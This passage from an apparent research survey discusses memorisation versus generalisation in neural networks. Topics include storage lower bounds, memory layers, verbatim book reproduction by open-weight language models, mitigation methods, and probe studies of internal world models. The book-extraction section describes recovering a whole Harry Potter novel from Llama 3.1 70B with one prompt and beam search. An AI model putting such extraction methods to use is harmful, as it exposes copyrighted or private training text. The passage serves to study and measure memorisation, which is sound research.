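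About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The researchers then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
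|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images that depended on just one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, memorising these training images helped with a few similar test images and hardly affected the rest.

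Some of this benefit comes from how researchers collected the images. The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. But over 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sources.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes counterfactual memorisation, which extends the score to text. It measures how much better models predict a text when that text was in their training data. Unlike the measure of Morris and colleagues, it needs no separate reference model, but it requires many training runs. It can also give a low score to a text with many copies, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data.

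*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### How much a learner has to remember

A learner may have to store much more about an example than its label, which takes only a few bits. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves this for tasks in which many types appear only once. In one task, each example is a list of d yes-or-no features. Each type fixes a small number of these features, and the rest are random. The learner must identify the type of each new example.

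Suppose there are 1,000 types and 10,000 binary features, and each type fixes about 400 of the features. Two examples of the same type agree on those 400 and on about half of the others, which makes about 5,200. Examples of different types agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner can therefore identify an example's type by finding the most similar stored example. But it can't tell from a single stored example which 400 features matter, so it has to keep a large share of all 10,000 bits.

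If the learner knew which features the type fixed, it would need to store only 20 of them, since an example of another type would match all 20 only about once in a million times. Recording their positions and values would take about 290 bits. Because the learner can't tell which features are relevant, most of what it has to store is irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learner trained on n examples of d bits each must retain a constant fraction of all nd bits to get close to the lowest possible error. In another task, predicting the next symbol in a string, it must retain almost everything about a large subset of the examples. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the feature task and, just by querying them, recovered an average of over 97 per cent of the bits in the one-off examples.

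These bounds hold for every learning algorithm, so changing the architecture, optimiser or regularisation can't avoid the required storage without losing accuracy. But they assume that the types are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language and images. If knowing about one species of bird helps with another, a learner may need to store less.

A learner has to remember less when it sees more examples of each type. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied how much a learner must remember beyond what describes the true source. With n examples of a type, this amount falls roughly as d/n in two of their tasks, so it is about a fifth as large with five examples as with one. In the feature task of Brown and colleagues, it falls as d/4ⁿ, so each extra example cuts it to a quarter.

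The fall is faster in the feature task because a type doesn't fix any feature that differs between two of its examples. Each extra example therefore rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant features. A larger share of the surviving features then matter, so the learner needs to keep only some of them. But more data doesn't necessarily reduce the total memorised, because a larger dataset may also contain new types that appear only once.

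### A model with a rule and exceptions

Linguists and cognitive scientists have long debated whether regular and irregular past tenses need separate mechanisms or can come from a single one. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a mathematical version of this problem. Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a fixed rule, which gives +1 if a weighted sum of the numbers is positive and −1 otherwise. With probability ε, the label is instead a "fact", chosen at random to be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts.

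They measure two kinds of error:

- The generalisation error is the probability that the trained learner breaks the rule on a new input.
- The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training data that the learner gets wrong.

A learner that had found the exact rule would have no generalisation error but would get half of the facts wrong. In training, the facts are the same as label noise. Studies of noisy labels usually measure only performance on new inputs, but here the learner must also recall the random labels.

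Farné and colleagues analyse three learners. The linear model takes a weighted sum of the inputs. The random-features model first passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. When that layer is infinitely wide, the random-features model becomes kernel regression, the third learner. Each learner minimises its loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of its weights.

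The linear model can't do well on both measures at any value of λ. Random-features models do better as they get wider. Kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs, explain why. In high dimensions, two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so their similarity depends almost entirely on the linear part of the kernel, whose size is μ₁². The nonlinear part, of size μ⋆², matters only when the kernel compares an input with itself. It lets the learner store one input's label with almost no effect on predictions for other inputs, as the private features did in the earlier example of benign overfitting.

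If the loss is squared error, the generalisation error depends on the kernel and the penalty only through the ratio

(λ + μ⋆²) / μ₁²

and is lowest when this ratio equals π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, or about 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts. Both λ and μ⋆² help the learner find the rule by reducing the influence of random labels on the linear part. But they have opposite effects on recall, since μ⋆² gives the learner somewhere to store the facts, while λ penalises storing them. Regularisation can therefore improve the rule and harm recall at the same time.

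The table shows the results of their equations when a tenth of the labels are facts, there are two rule-following examples per input dimension, and λ is chosen to minimise generalisation error. In the Gaussian kernel, similarity falls off faster when the adjustable setting η is larger.

| Learner | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Generalisation error | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 | 20.8% | 24% |
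| Kernel from S-shaped (erf) units | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% |
| Kernel from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian kernel, η = 1.205 | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% |
| Gaussian kernel, η = 2 | 2.19 | 21.2% | 0% |

With η = 1.205, the Gaussian kernel's nonlinear part alone gives the ideal ratio, so the best penalty is practically zero and the learner also recalls every fact. Kernels with a smaller nonlinear part need a larger penalty to learn the rule equally well, which makes them forget some facts. A kernel with a larger nonlinear part recalls every fact but learns the rule slightly less well. The ideal ratio rises with the share of facts and is about 1.45 when ε is 0.2.

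The choice of loss also matters. With hinge loss, which stops penalising an answer once it is right by a large enough margin, no kernel achieves both the best generalisation and perfect recall, although some come close. Kernel methods also learn the rule more slowly than the best possible method. Quadrupling a large dataset halves their generalisation error, while the best method would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues proved the kernel rate for squared error and found it numerically for hinge loss. It is an open question whether any network can match the best rate and still recall the facts.

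### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues tested whether learning the features changes the trade-off by training ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars, a fifth of the training set. They trained each network without weight decay, then froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths.

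With random, untrained features, the output layer that was most accurate on new images of cats and dogs failed to recall a substantial fraction of the car labels. Training a two-layer network improved both its accuracy on new images and its recall of the car labels, but some of the trade-off between the two remained. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the output layer that was most accurate on new images still recalled every car label.

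The four-layer network also differed from the two-layer one in other ways, so its depth may not be the reason. The task is easier than the mathematical version because the isolated facts are all labels on images of cars, which the network can distinguish from cats and dogs by appearance. Storing 1,228 random binary labels takes only 1,228 bits, far below the capacity of a network with 2.7 million parameters. The experiment shows that learned features can support a rule and isolated facts together, but not that training will generally produce such features.

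### Storing facts outside the main network

Engineers can also store facts in a separate component. In retrieval designs, the model searches an external collection of text, which developers can update without retraining the model. Memory layers instead store information in trained parameters but use only a few of them at a time. The network compares a query with a large set of keys and reads the entries whose keys match best, so adding entries requires little extra computation.

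In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) built memories with up to 128 billion parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary models trained with more than twice the computation, with the largest gains on factual tasks.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), researchers at Apple tried to separate common from rare knowledge. They combined a 160-million-parameter model with 18 million parameters fetched from a memory bank for each document. The combination performed about as well as a regular model with more than twice as many parameters. However, the whole bank has 4.6 billion parameters, so the design saves computation rather than storage.

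*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory from DeepSeek and Peking University that uses the last two or three tokens to look up stored vectors in a large table. A gate adjusts how much each vector contributes, depending on the context. The table suits names and set phrases, but it has to store a fact separately for each wording.

The researchers added Engram to a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") but uses only a few for each token. They removed some experts and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram's memory. The models with and without Engram both had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

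| Test | Experts only (%) | Experts and Engram (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Engram improved performance on the reasoning tasks more than on the trivia questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer uses its early layers to reconstruct familiar phrases. In earlier research, a model took about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. Looking up the phrase instead leaves more layers for other work. The fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it, which is consistent with this explanation.

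Memory could not replace computation, though. Smaller models performed best when the memory had 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Giving it much more made predictions worse.

When the researchers switched off Engram, the trained model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the text provided. Much of the model's factual knowledge therefore depended on Engram's table. These figures may exaggerate the separation between factual recall and reading comprehension, because the model had never trained without Engram. The researchers applied no weight decay to the table, which fits the finding of Farné and colleagues that regularisation can harm recall.

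The main drawback is the amount of memory required. In a speed test, the researchers attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two smaller models and kept it in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. At 16 bits per parameter, such a table takes up 200 gigabytes. The table slowed the models by only 1.9 and 2.8 per cent, because the program can identify the required entries from the text alone and fetch them in advance.

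### A small model that reasons but knows little

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes further in a July 2024 statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He argues that language models are so large because their training makes them memorise the internet. Demonstrations of thinking are mixed with facts in that text, so large models would first have to rewrite it. Each generation of models would help prepare data for the next, until there was a "perfect training set". A model the size of GPT-2 trained on it would be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might forget some chemistry.

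The lower bounds on memory offer some support for rewriting the data. In the feature task, a learner with one example must store thousands of bits because it doesn't know which features matter. A larger model that had seen many examples of the type could supply the 20 features that identify it, which take about 290 bits. Under the proposal, rewriting the data would reduce the need to memorise, and the loss could stay the same.

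But rewriting can't remove facts that are both unpredictable and necessary. If users ask about rare subjects, the small model must either store the answers or look them up. If it looks them up, the lower bounds apply to the model and its external store together.

It is also unclear how little a model can know and still reason well. Following an argument requires knowing word meanings, irregular forms and background facts, and Engram improved reasoning by adding a store of common phrases. An experiment that involved switching off this store supports a division between recalling facts and reading a supplied text. It provides less evidence about tasks that mix knowledge and reasoning, because Cheng and colleagues considered those results too noisy to interpret.

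A small model would also need to detect when it lacks a fact. Farné and colleagues give an example from the ChatGPT conversation that led to their own model. When Zdeborová asked for earlier research on learning rules and exceptions together, ChatGPT described a nonexistent paper and attributed it to three real researchers. It had learned what a plausible reference looks like, but this wasn't enough to identify which papers exist.

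## Books that language models reproduce word for word

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models with publicly available weights for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but one could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

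### Measuring an exact continuation

The researchers took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 as a prompt, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token in turn. A single pass through the model gives all of them, so the researchers didn't need to generate thousands of continuations and count the matches.

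The product shrinks quickly over 50 tokens. The table shows what happens if the model gives every correct token the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^(−16) | about 1 quadrillion |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1 per cent. Guessing at random among 32,000 tokens would produce a 50-token passage about once in 10^225 tries. A fairer comparison is with a good model that has never seen the text. If that model needs 3 bits per token, it needs 150 bits for the passage and would produce it about once in 10^45 tries. A probability of 0.1 per cent corresponds to only about 10 bits, so a model that reaches it needs about 140 fewer bits than the model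 that has never seen the text.

Some passages, such as copyright notices and famous quotations, pass the test because they appear in many places besides the book. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely copied quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including some from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, excluding stock text, only one of about 62,000 passages had at least a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced, even with longer prompts.

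### Between nothing and nearly everything

The researchers tested each whole book by moving the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. All 200 books came from Books3, a file-sharing collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

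The table gives the coverage of six books in per cent. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 2.6 | 34.8 | 96.3 | 58.2 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9 | 16.2 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.6 |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
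| *The Alchemist* | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 49.1 | 5.8 |
| *Beloved* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most of the models tested, but it could reproduce less than 2 per cent of most books. It could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of the passages that the researchers drew at random from Books3. A model with such a low average could still have memorised several books almost completely.

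Larger models generally memorised more, but size does not explain the whole pattern. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are nearly the same size, and Meta trained both on Books3, yet only the newer model memorised *Ulysses*. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had 12 per cent coverage of the Harry Potter book. The differences must come from how the companies trained these models, but nobody has isolated the cause.

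The coverage test uses the book's own text for every prompt, so high coverage does not mean that someone could get the book out of the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover the Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B with a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program generated 50 tokens at a time using beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It then fed the output back as the next prompt. The only other help was inserting the next chapter heading at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers stress that this is an extreme case. The book would take up about a millionth of the model's capacity, based on Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate.

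### What a match is evidence of

The threshold of 0.1 per cent was deliberately cautious. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a comparison between training text and similar text the model had never seen. They first tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from later entries. When the target was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.5 per cent of the training passages exactly, but also about 1.8 per cent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

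For individual books, the comparison was a recent book by the same author. The threshold for the older book was the highest probability that any passage in the recent one reached, excluding its quotations from older works. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was about 10^(−21), which leads to a very different estimate of how much the model memorised.

| Standard applied to *The Da Vinci Code* | Share of the book |
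|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.1 per cent | 10.1% |
| 95 per cent chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% |
| More probable than any passage in the unseen book | 68.5% |

The model thus holds information about most of the book that no user could extract by repeated sampling. A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that is both more probable than comparable unseen text and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts. The 68.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how well the new book matches the old one, because a single book sets the threshold and the method gives no error rate.

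They also dispute a view they attribute to Morris and colleagues, among others, that reproducing a text is unreliable evidence of memorisation because models can complete text that was not in their training data. They reply that the training data may have contained near-copies of the supposedly unseen text, and that a matched comparison allows for predictability anyway. In practice the two sides are fairly close, because the reference model of Morris and colleagues and the unseen book in the matched comparison are both used to subtract what a model could have predicted without storing the text.

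### Why some texts and not others

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* identified model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length as the main influences on memorisation, using GPT-Neo models trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that a model could complete exactly by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the data. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 per cent of passages when given 50-token prompts and 65 per cent when given 450-token prompts. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so these percentages do not apply to the collection as a whole. A GPT-2 model trained on other text completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo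 model of similar size, so better general prediction does not explain the GPT-Neo results.

Longer prompts also uncovered more memorised text from books. With 800-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. But some passages in other books could not be extracted at any prompt length, so a long prompt does not make every text look memorised.

Alice's two-part code helps explain the effect of repetition. Storing a book that appears once saves nothing overall, but storing a 300,000-bit book that appears 50 times saves about 14.7 million bits. Even a learner that minimised total description length would therefore store a much-copied book, so reciting one is consistent with good compression of the training data. This also fits the pattern within *Beloved*, where the seven largest models all memorised the same two parts. These parts contain famous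 quotations that the researchers found copied across the internet.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models also memorise a passage from its near-duplicates, which differ from it in a few words. Near-duplicates are common in The Pile, where a tenth of the sequences that appear 32 times also have more than 32 near-duplicates. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, estimates that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If a program removed 49 of 50 exact copies of a passage but missed 50 near-duplicates, the model would still memorise the passage roughly as if it had seen 41 exact copies.

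Predictable text is easier to memorise. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites a study that found a linear relationship between a text's unpredictability (entropy) and the number of edits separating the model's version from the original. Repetition can override this effect. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that structurally complex passages were harder to memorise when they had few duplicates, but that complexity made almost no difference when they had very many.

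Predictable text can also look memorised when it isn't. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found high overlap between the models' output and the original text for tables, recipe lists and contents pages. It attributed this mostly to the models having learned the template. A long match in a list of ingredients is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than an equally long match in a novel.

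### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before training. *Merlin* cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which deduplication cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. It does not seem to make models worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web text could outperform models trained on curated collections. The main drawback is the computation required, though faster methods have reduced the job from weeks to hours. Deduplication can also miss near-duplicates, and a few remaining copies can be enough for a model to memorise a passage.

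*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to leave some of a passage's tokens out of the training loss. The model reads these tokens but never learns to predict them in that passage. A fixed rule based on the text picks the tokens, so training skips the same ones each time the passage recurs. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token.

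*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested this on models with up to 8 billion parameters. After 128 exposures to a text, the largest ordinary model scored above 0.95 for most passages on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained with the altered loss stayed below 0.4. They performed about as well as ordinary models on standard benchmarks, even though their training skipped 2 per cent of the tokens.

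The test used 500-token continuations, which would contain about ten skipped tokens, whereas a 50-token continuation would contain about one. If the model gave that skipped token a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99, it would still produce the 50 tokens about 6 per cent of the time, far above the threshold of Cooper and colleagues. Skipping so few tokens therefore prevents long recitations better than short ones, and the model can still store everything between the skipped tokens. *Apertus*, whose models were trained with this loss, names near-duplicates as the loss's key weakness. A small change in wording can change which tokens are skipped, so the model may learn from one copy the tokens that were skipped in another.

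*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a training method aimed at confining memorised text to parts of the network that developers can remove. Every training sequence uses a set of shared neurons along with a few "sink" neurons assigned to that sequence. In ordinary training, other data repeatedly overwrite what the network has memorised about a sequence, so the network has to relearn it. Sink neurons are active less often, so their contents are overwritten less and memorised detail builds up there faster than in the shared neurons. Liu and Lu could not cleanly separate memorised errors from the rule for addition by selecting neurons after training, which suggests why imposing the separation from the start may help. The drawback is that the method reserves part of the network for material that developers intend to discard, including any isolated facts that would have been useful.

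Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for a text that appears once. For a text that appears 20 times, the guarantee allows a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, which is practically no protection. The method is therefore weakest for the much-copied books that models memorise best. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* lists its drawbacks, as of 2022, as heavy computation, slow training and poor model performance. Differential privacy also restricts the useful memorisation of rare cases that Feldman describes, because it limits the influence of single examples.

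### Whether the model is a copy

Deployed chat models have also reproduced memorised text, and courts have begun to consider whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) contrasts two rulings from late 2025. A court in Munich held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. US courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data but, according to Lemley and Cooper, have not yet decided whether memorised text makes a model a copy.

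Lemley, who has represented AI companies in such cases, and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B would probably meet that test, while most of what the same model stores of *The Da Vinci Code* would not. Lemley and Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. The legal risk is greatest for models with public weights, because every download could count as distributing a copy, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Cooper and colleagues point out that the large differences between books also make it hard for authors to sue as a group, since each author may need separate evidence that a particular model memorised their book.

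## Whether good predictors build a unified internal model

A language model that can recite a novel must also handle sentences nobody has written before, and the stored novel reveals little about how the model organises that more general ability. Representational optimists expect a model's internal organisation to improve as its predictions improve, mainly because of an argument about compression.

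### From compression to a model of the source

Suppose a 10,000-bit program produced some text, apart from unpredictable noise. Another model that uses 0.01 more bits per token than the program to encode the text will have used 10,000 more bits after a million tokens. Beyond that point, Alice's two-part message is shorter if she sends the true program, even if the other model takes no bits to describe. The model that best compresses a large enough dataset must therefore predict almost as well as the source. Optimists conclude that a good enough predictor contains a description of the source.

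That conclusion doesn't follow for a trained network. A patchwork of special cases might take a million bits to describe and make the same predictions as the 10,000-bit program. Alice would prefer the program, but the loss doesn't depend on the model's length. Even if something penalises long descriptions, training may not produce the short one, as with the parity network that Shaw and colleagues had to write by hand.

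Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that patchworks are the normal outcome because networks can fit data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough. For example, in Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a network with 697 parameters learned a hilly landscape from 262,144 points generated by a formula. The network's version is made of many flat pieces joined at the edges. It is far smaller than the data and follows the hills closely, but it does not contain the formula. Outside the region covered by the data, the formula's waves keep repeating, while the network's surface eventually continues in straight lines.

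A weaker version of the optimistic argument holds. If two histories lead to different futures, a perfect predictor must make different predictions for them, so it must retain the information that distinguishes them. But it can process histories that lead to the same future in unrelated ways, as long as its predictions for them are the same.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

The best-known evidence that good predictors build a unified internal model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20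 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers left out of training every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on those games was still only 0.02 per cent, which recall of stored games can't explain.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the transformer's activations (the outputs of its units). The probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained transformer. Because a probe might work out the board by itself, the researchers also altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The transformer's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, so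 it was using the board information in its activations. On average, the predicted set of moves differed from the set legal on the altered board by 0.12 moves after the alteration, and by 2.68 without it.

These probes needed a hidden layer of their own, and simpler linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, as the earlier ones had been. This works because the transformer predicts moves for both players in turn.

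Probes can also mislead because a network may represent one feature more strongly than another it relies on equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features that mattered equally for the task. The networks represented simpler features, and those learned earlier, more strongly, even when they had learned all the features equally well. How easily a probe finds a feature is therefore a poor measure of how much the network relies on it, and the altered boards are better evidence than the probe scores.

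The board is a compact summary of the game so far. Sixty-four squares with three possible states take at most about 101 bits, and games that reach the same position by different routes can share one summary. This supports calling the step from board to next move compact in the reuse sense. The step from moves to board looks less compact. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the transformer updates the board using many local rules. One such rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was the last move and there are discs on B4 and C4.

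Othello needs about 1,000 local rules of this kind, one for each combination of starting square, direction and number of flipped discs. A person would use one rule in all eight directions. The thousand local rules still take up far less space than 20 million games, and they cover every possible game. A network could therefore compress its data enormously and generalise perfectly without learning a single general rule for flipping discs.

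### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the turns in between, such as north or south-west, but no map. The transformers almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could recover the current intersection over 90 per cent of the time.

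The researchers then tested whether the transformers treated places consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any list of turns possible after one is also possible after the other. If the routes reach different intersections, some lists should be possible after only one of them. Transformers trained on efficient routes often failed both tests.

The researchers also tried to draw a street map consistent with a transformer's routes. The map included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others or ran in directions that contradicted their labels. Occasional wrong turns are unlikely to explain these flaws, because the map was much cleaner when the researchers drew it from correct routes with random errors added. The flaws also affected navigation. When the researchers forced a detour at 1 per cent of steps, the share of valid journeys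 from a transformer trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

The choice of training data made a large difference. A transformer trained on random walks through the city did much better on the consistency tests and coped well with detours, though it also had far more data. Similarly, in Othello, a transformer trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Efficient taxi routes and expert games rarely include unusual situations, so inconsistencies there add almost nothing to the training loss. Random play includes these situations constantly, so a patchwork model can have a higher training loss, as it can when varied data exposes shortcuts in image classification.

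### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and described the forces it predicted using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

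In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas recovered from the transformer looked nothing like this, and they changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simpler learner that had access to the true state of each system.

The obvious reply is that predicting an orbit doesn't require a law of force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and we record its position at equal intervals. Each coordinate then follows the rule

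next = 2 cos θ × current − previous

where θ is the angle the planet covers in one interval. If θ is 10°, the multiplier is 1.970, and the coordinates 1 and 0.985 give a next value of 0.940, which is correct. A network can estimate the multiplier from earlier positions without representing any mass, distance or force. A spring, whose pull grows with distance, would produce the same circular motion, so the positions from one such orbit don't even reveal which law is at work. Ellipses carry more information, but a network that sees enough earlier positions can fit the ellipse directly.

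This reply is a fair defence of the transformer, but it implies that a network can predict well without a unified model. The two laws give different predictions for a planet at a new distance, and a network can fit each orbit separately without determining which prediction is correct.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers learned to fit ellipses once researchers represented positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the earlier positions. When the researchers also restricted the transformers to the most recent positions, they could no longer fit a whole curve and came to represent forces instead. The task was always to predict the next position, so the form of the data and the limit on how many positions the transformers received determined which kind of model they learned.

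Vafa, Chang and colleagues also took a transformer that predicted legal Othello moves and trained it to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true board. We should expect this if training retains mainly the distinctions that matter for the next prediction. This finding also qualifies the earlier probe results, since a network learning something new may not use the information that a probe can extract from it.

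### Compressed representations in language models

*Learning is Forgetting*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, gives evidence for optimism from language models themselves. It reports that their internal representations first expand during pretraining and then compress, ending close to a theoretical limit. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares this with the MP3 format, which discards sounds that people can't hear. The goal of predicting the next token determines what a language model can discard, and later training on human preferences changes this by changing the goal.

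The theory behind this, called the information bottleneck, measures how many bits a representation retains about its input and how many it retains about the output. An ideal representation drops every detail of the input that doesn't help predict the output. For example, suppose there are eight equally likely contexts, and the next word is "yes" after four of them and "no" after the other four. Identifying the context takes 3 bits, but predicting the word takes only 1. A representation that keeps all 3 bits predicts no better than one that keeps only the useful bit, so again the loss alone doesn't favour either.

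Compression in this sense concerns activations, not weights. A network could sort the eight contexts into two groups with a rule or a stored table of eight entries, and its representation would hold 1 bit either way. The finding therefore supports the claim that language models build compact summaries of text, which later layers can use for many inputs at once. It doesn't establish that the weights have a short description or that one mechanism produces the summaries.

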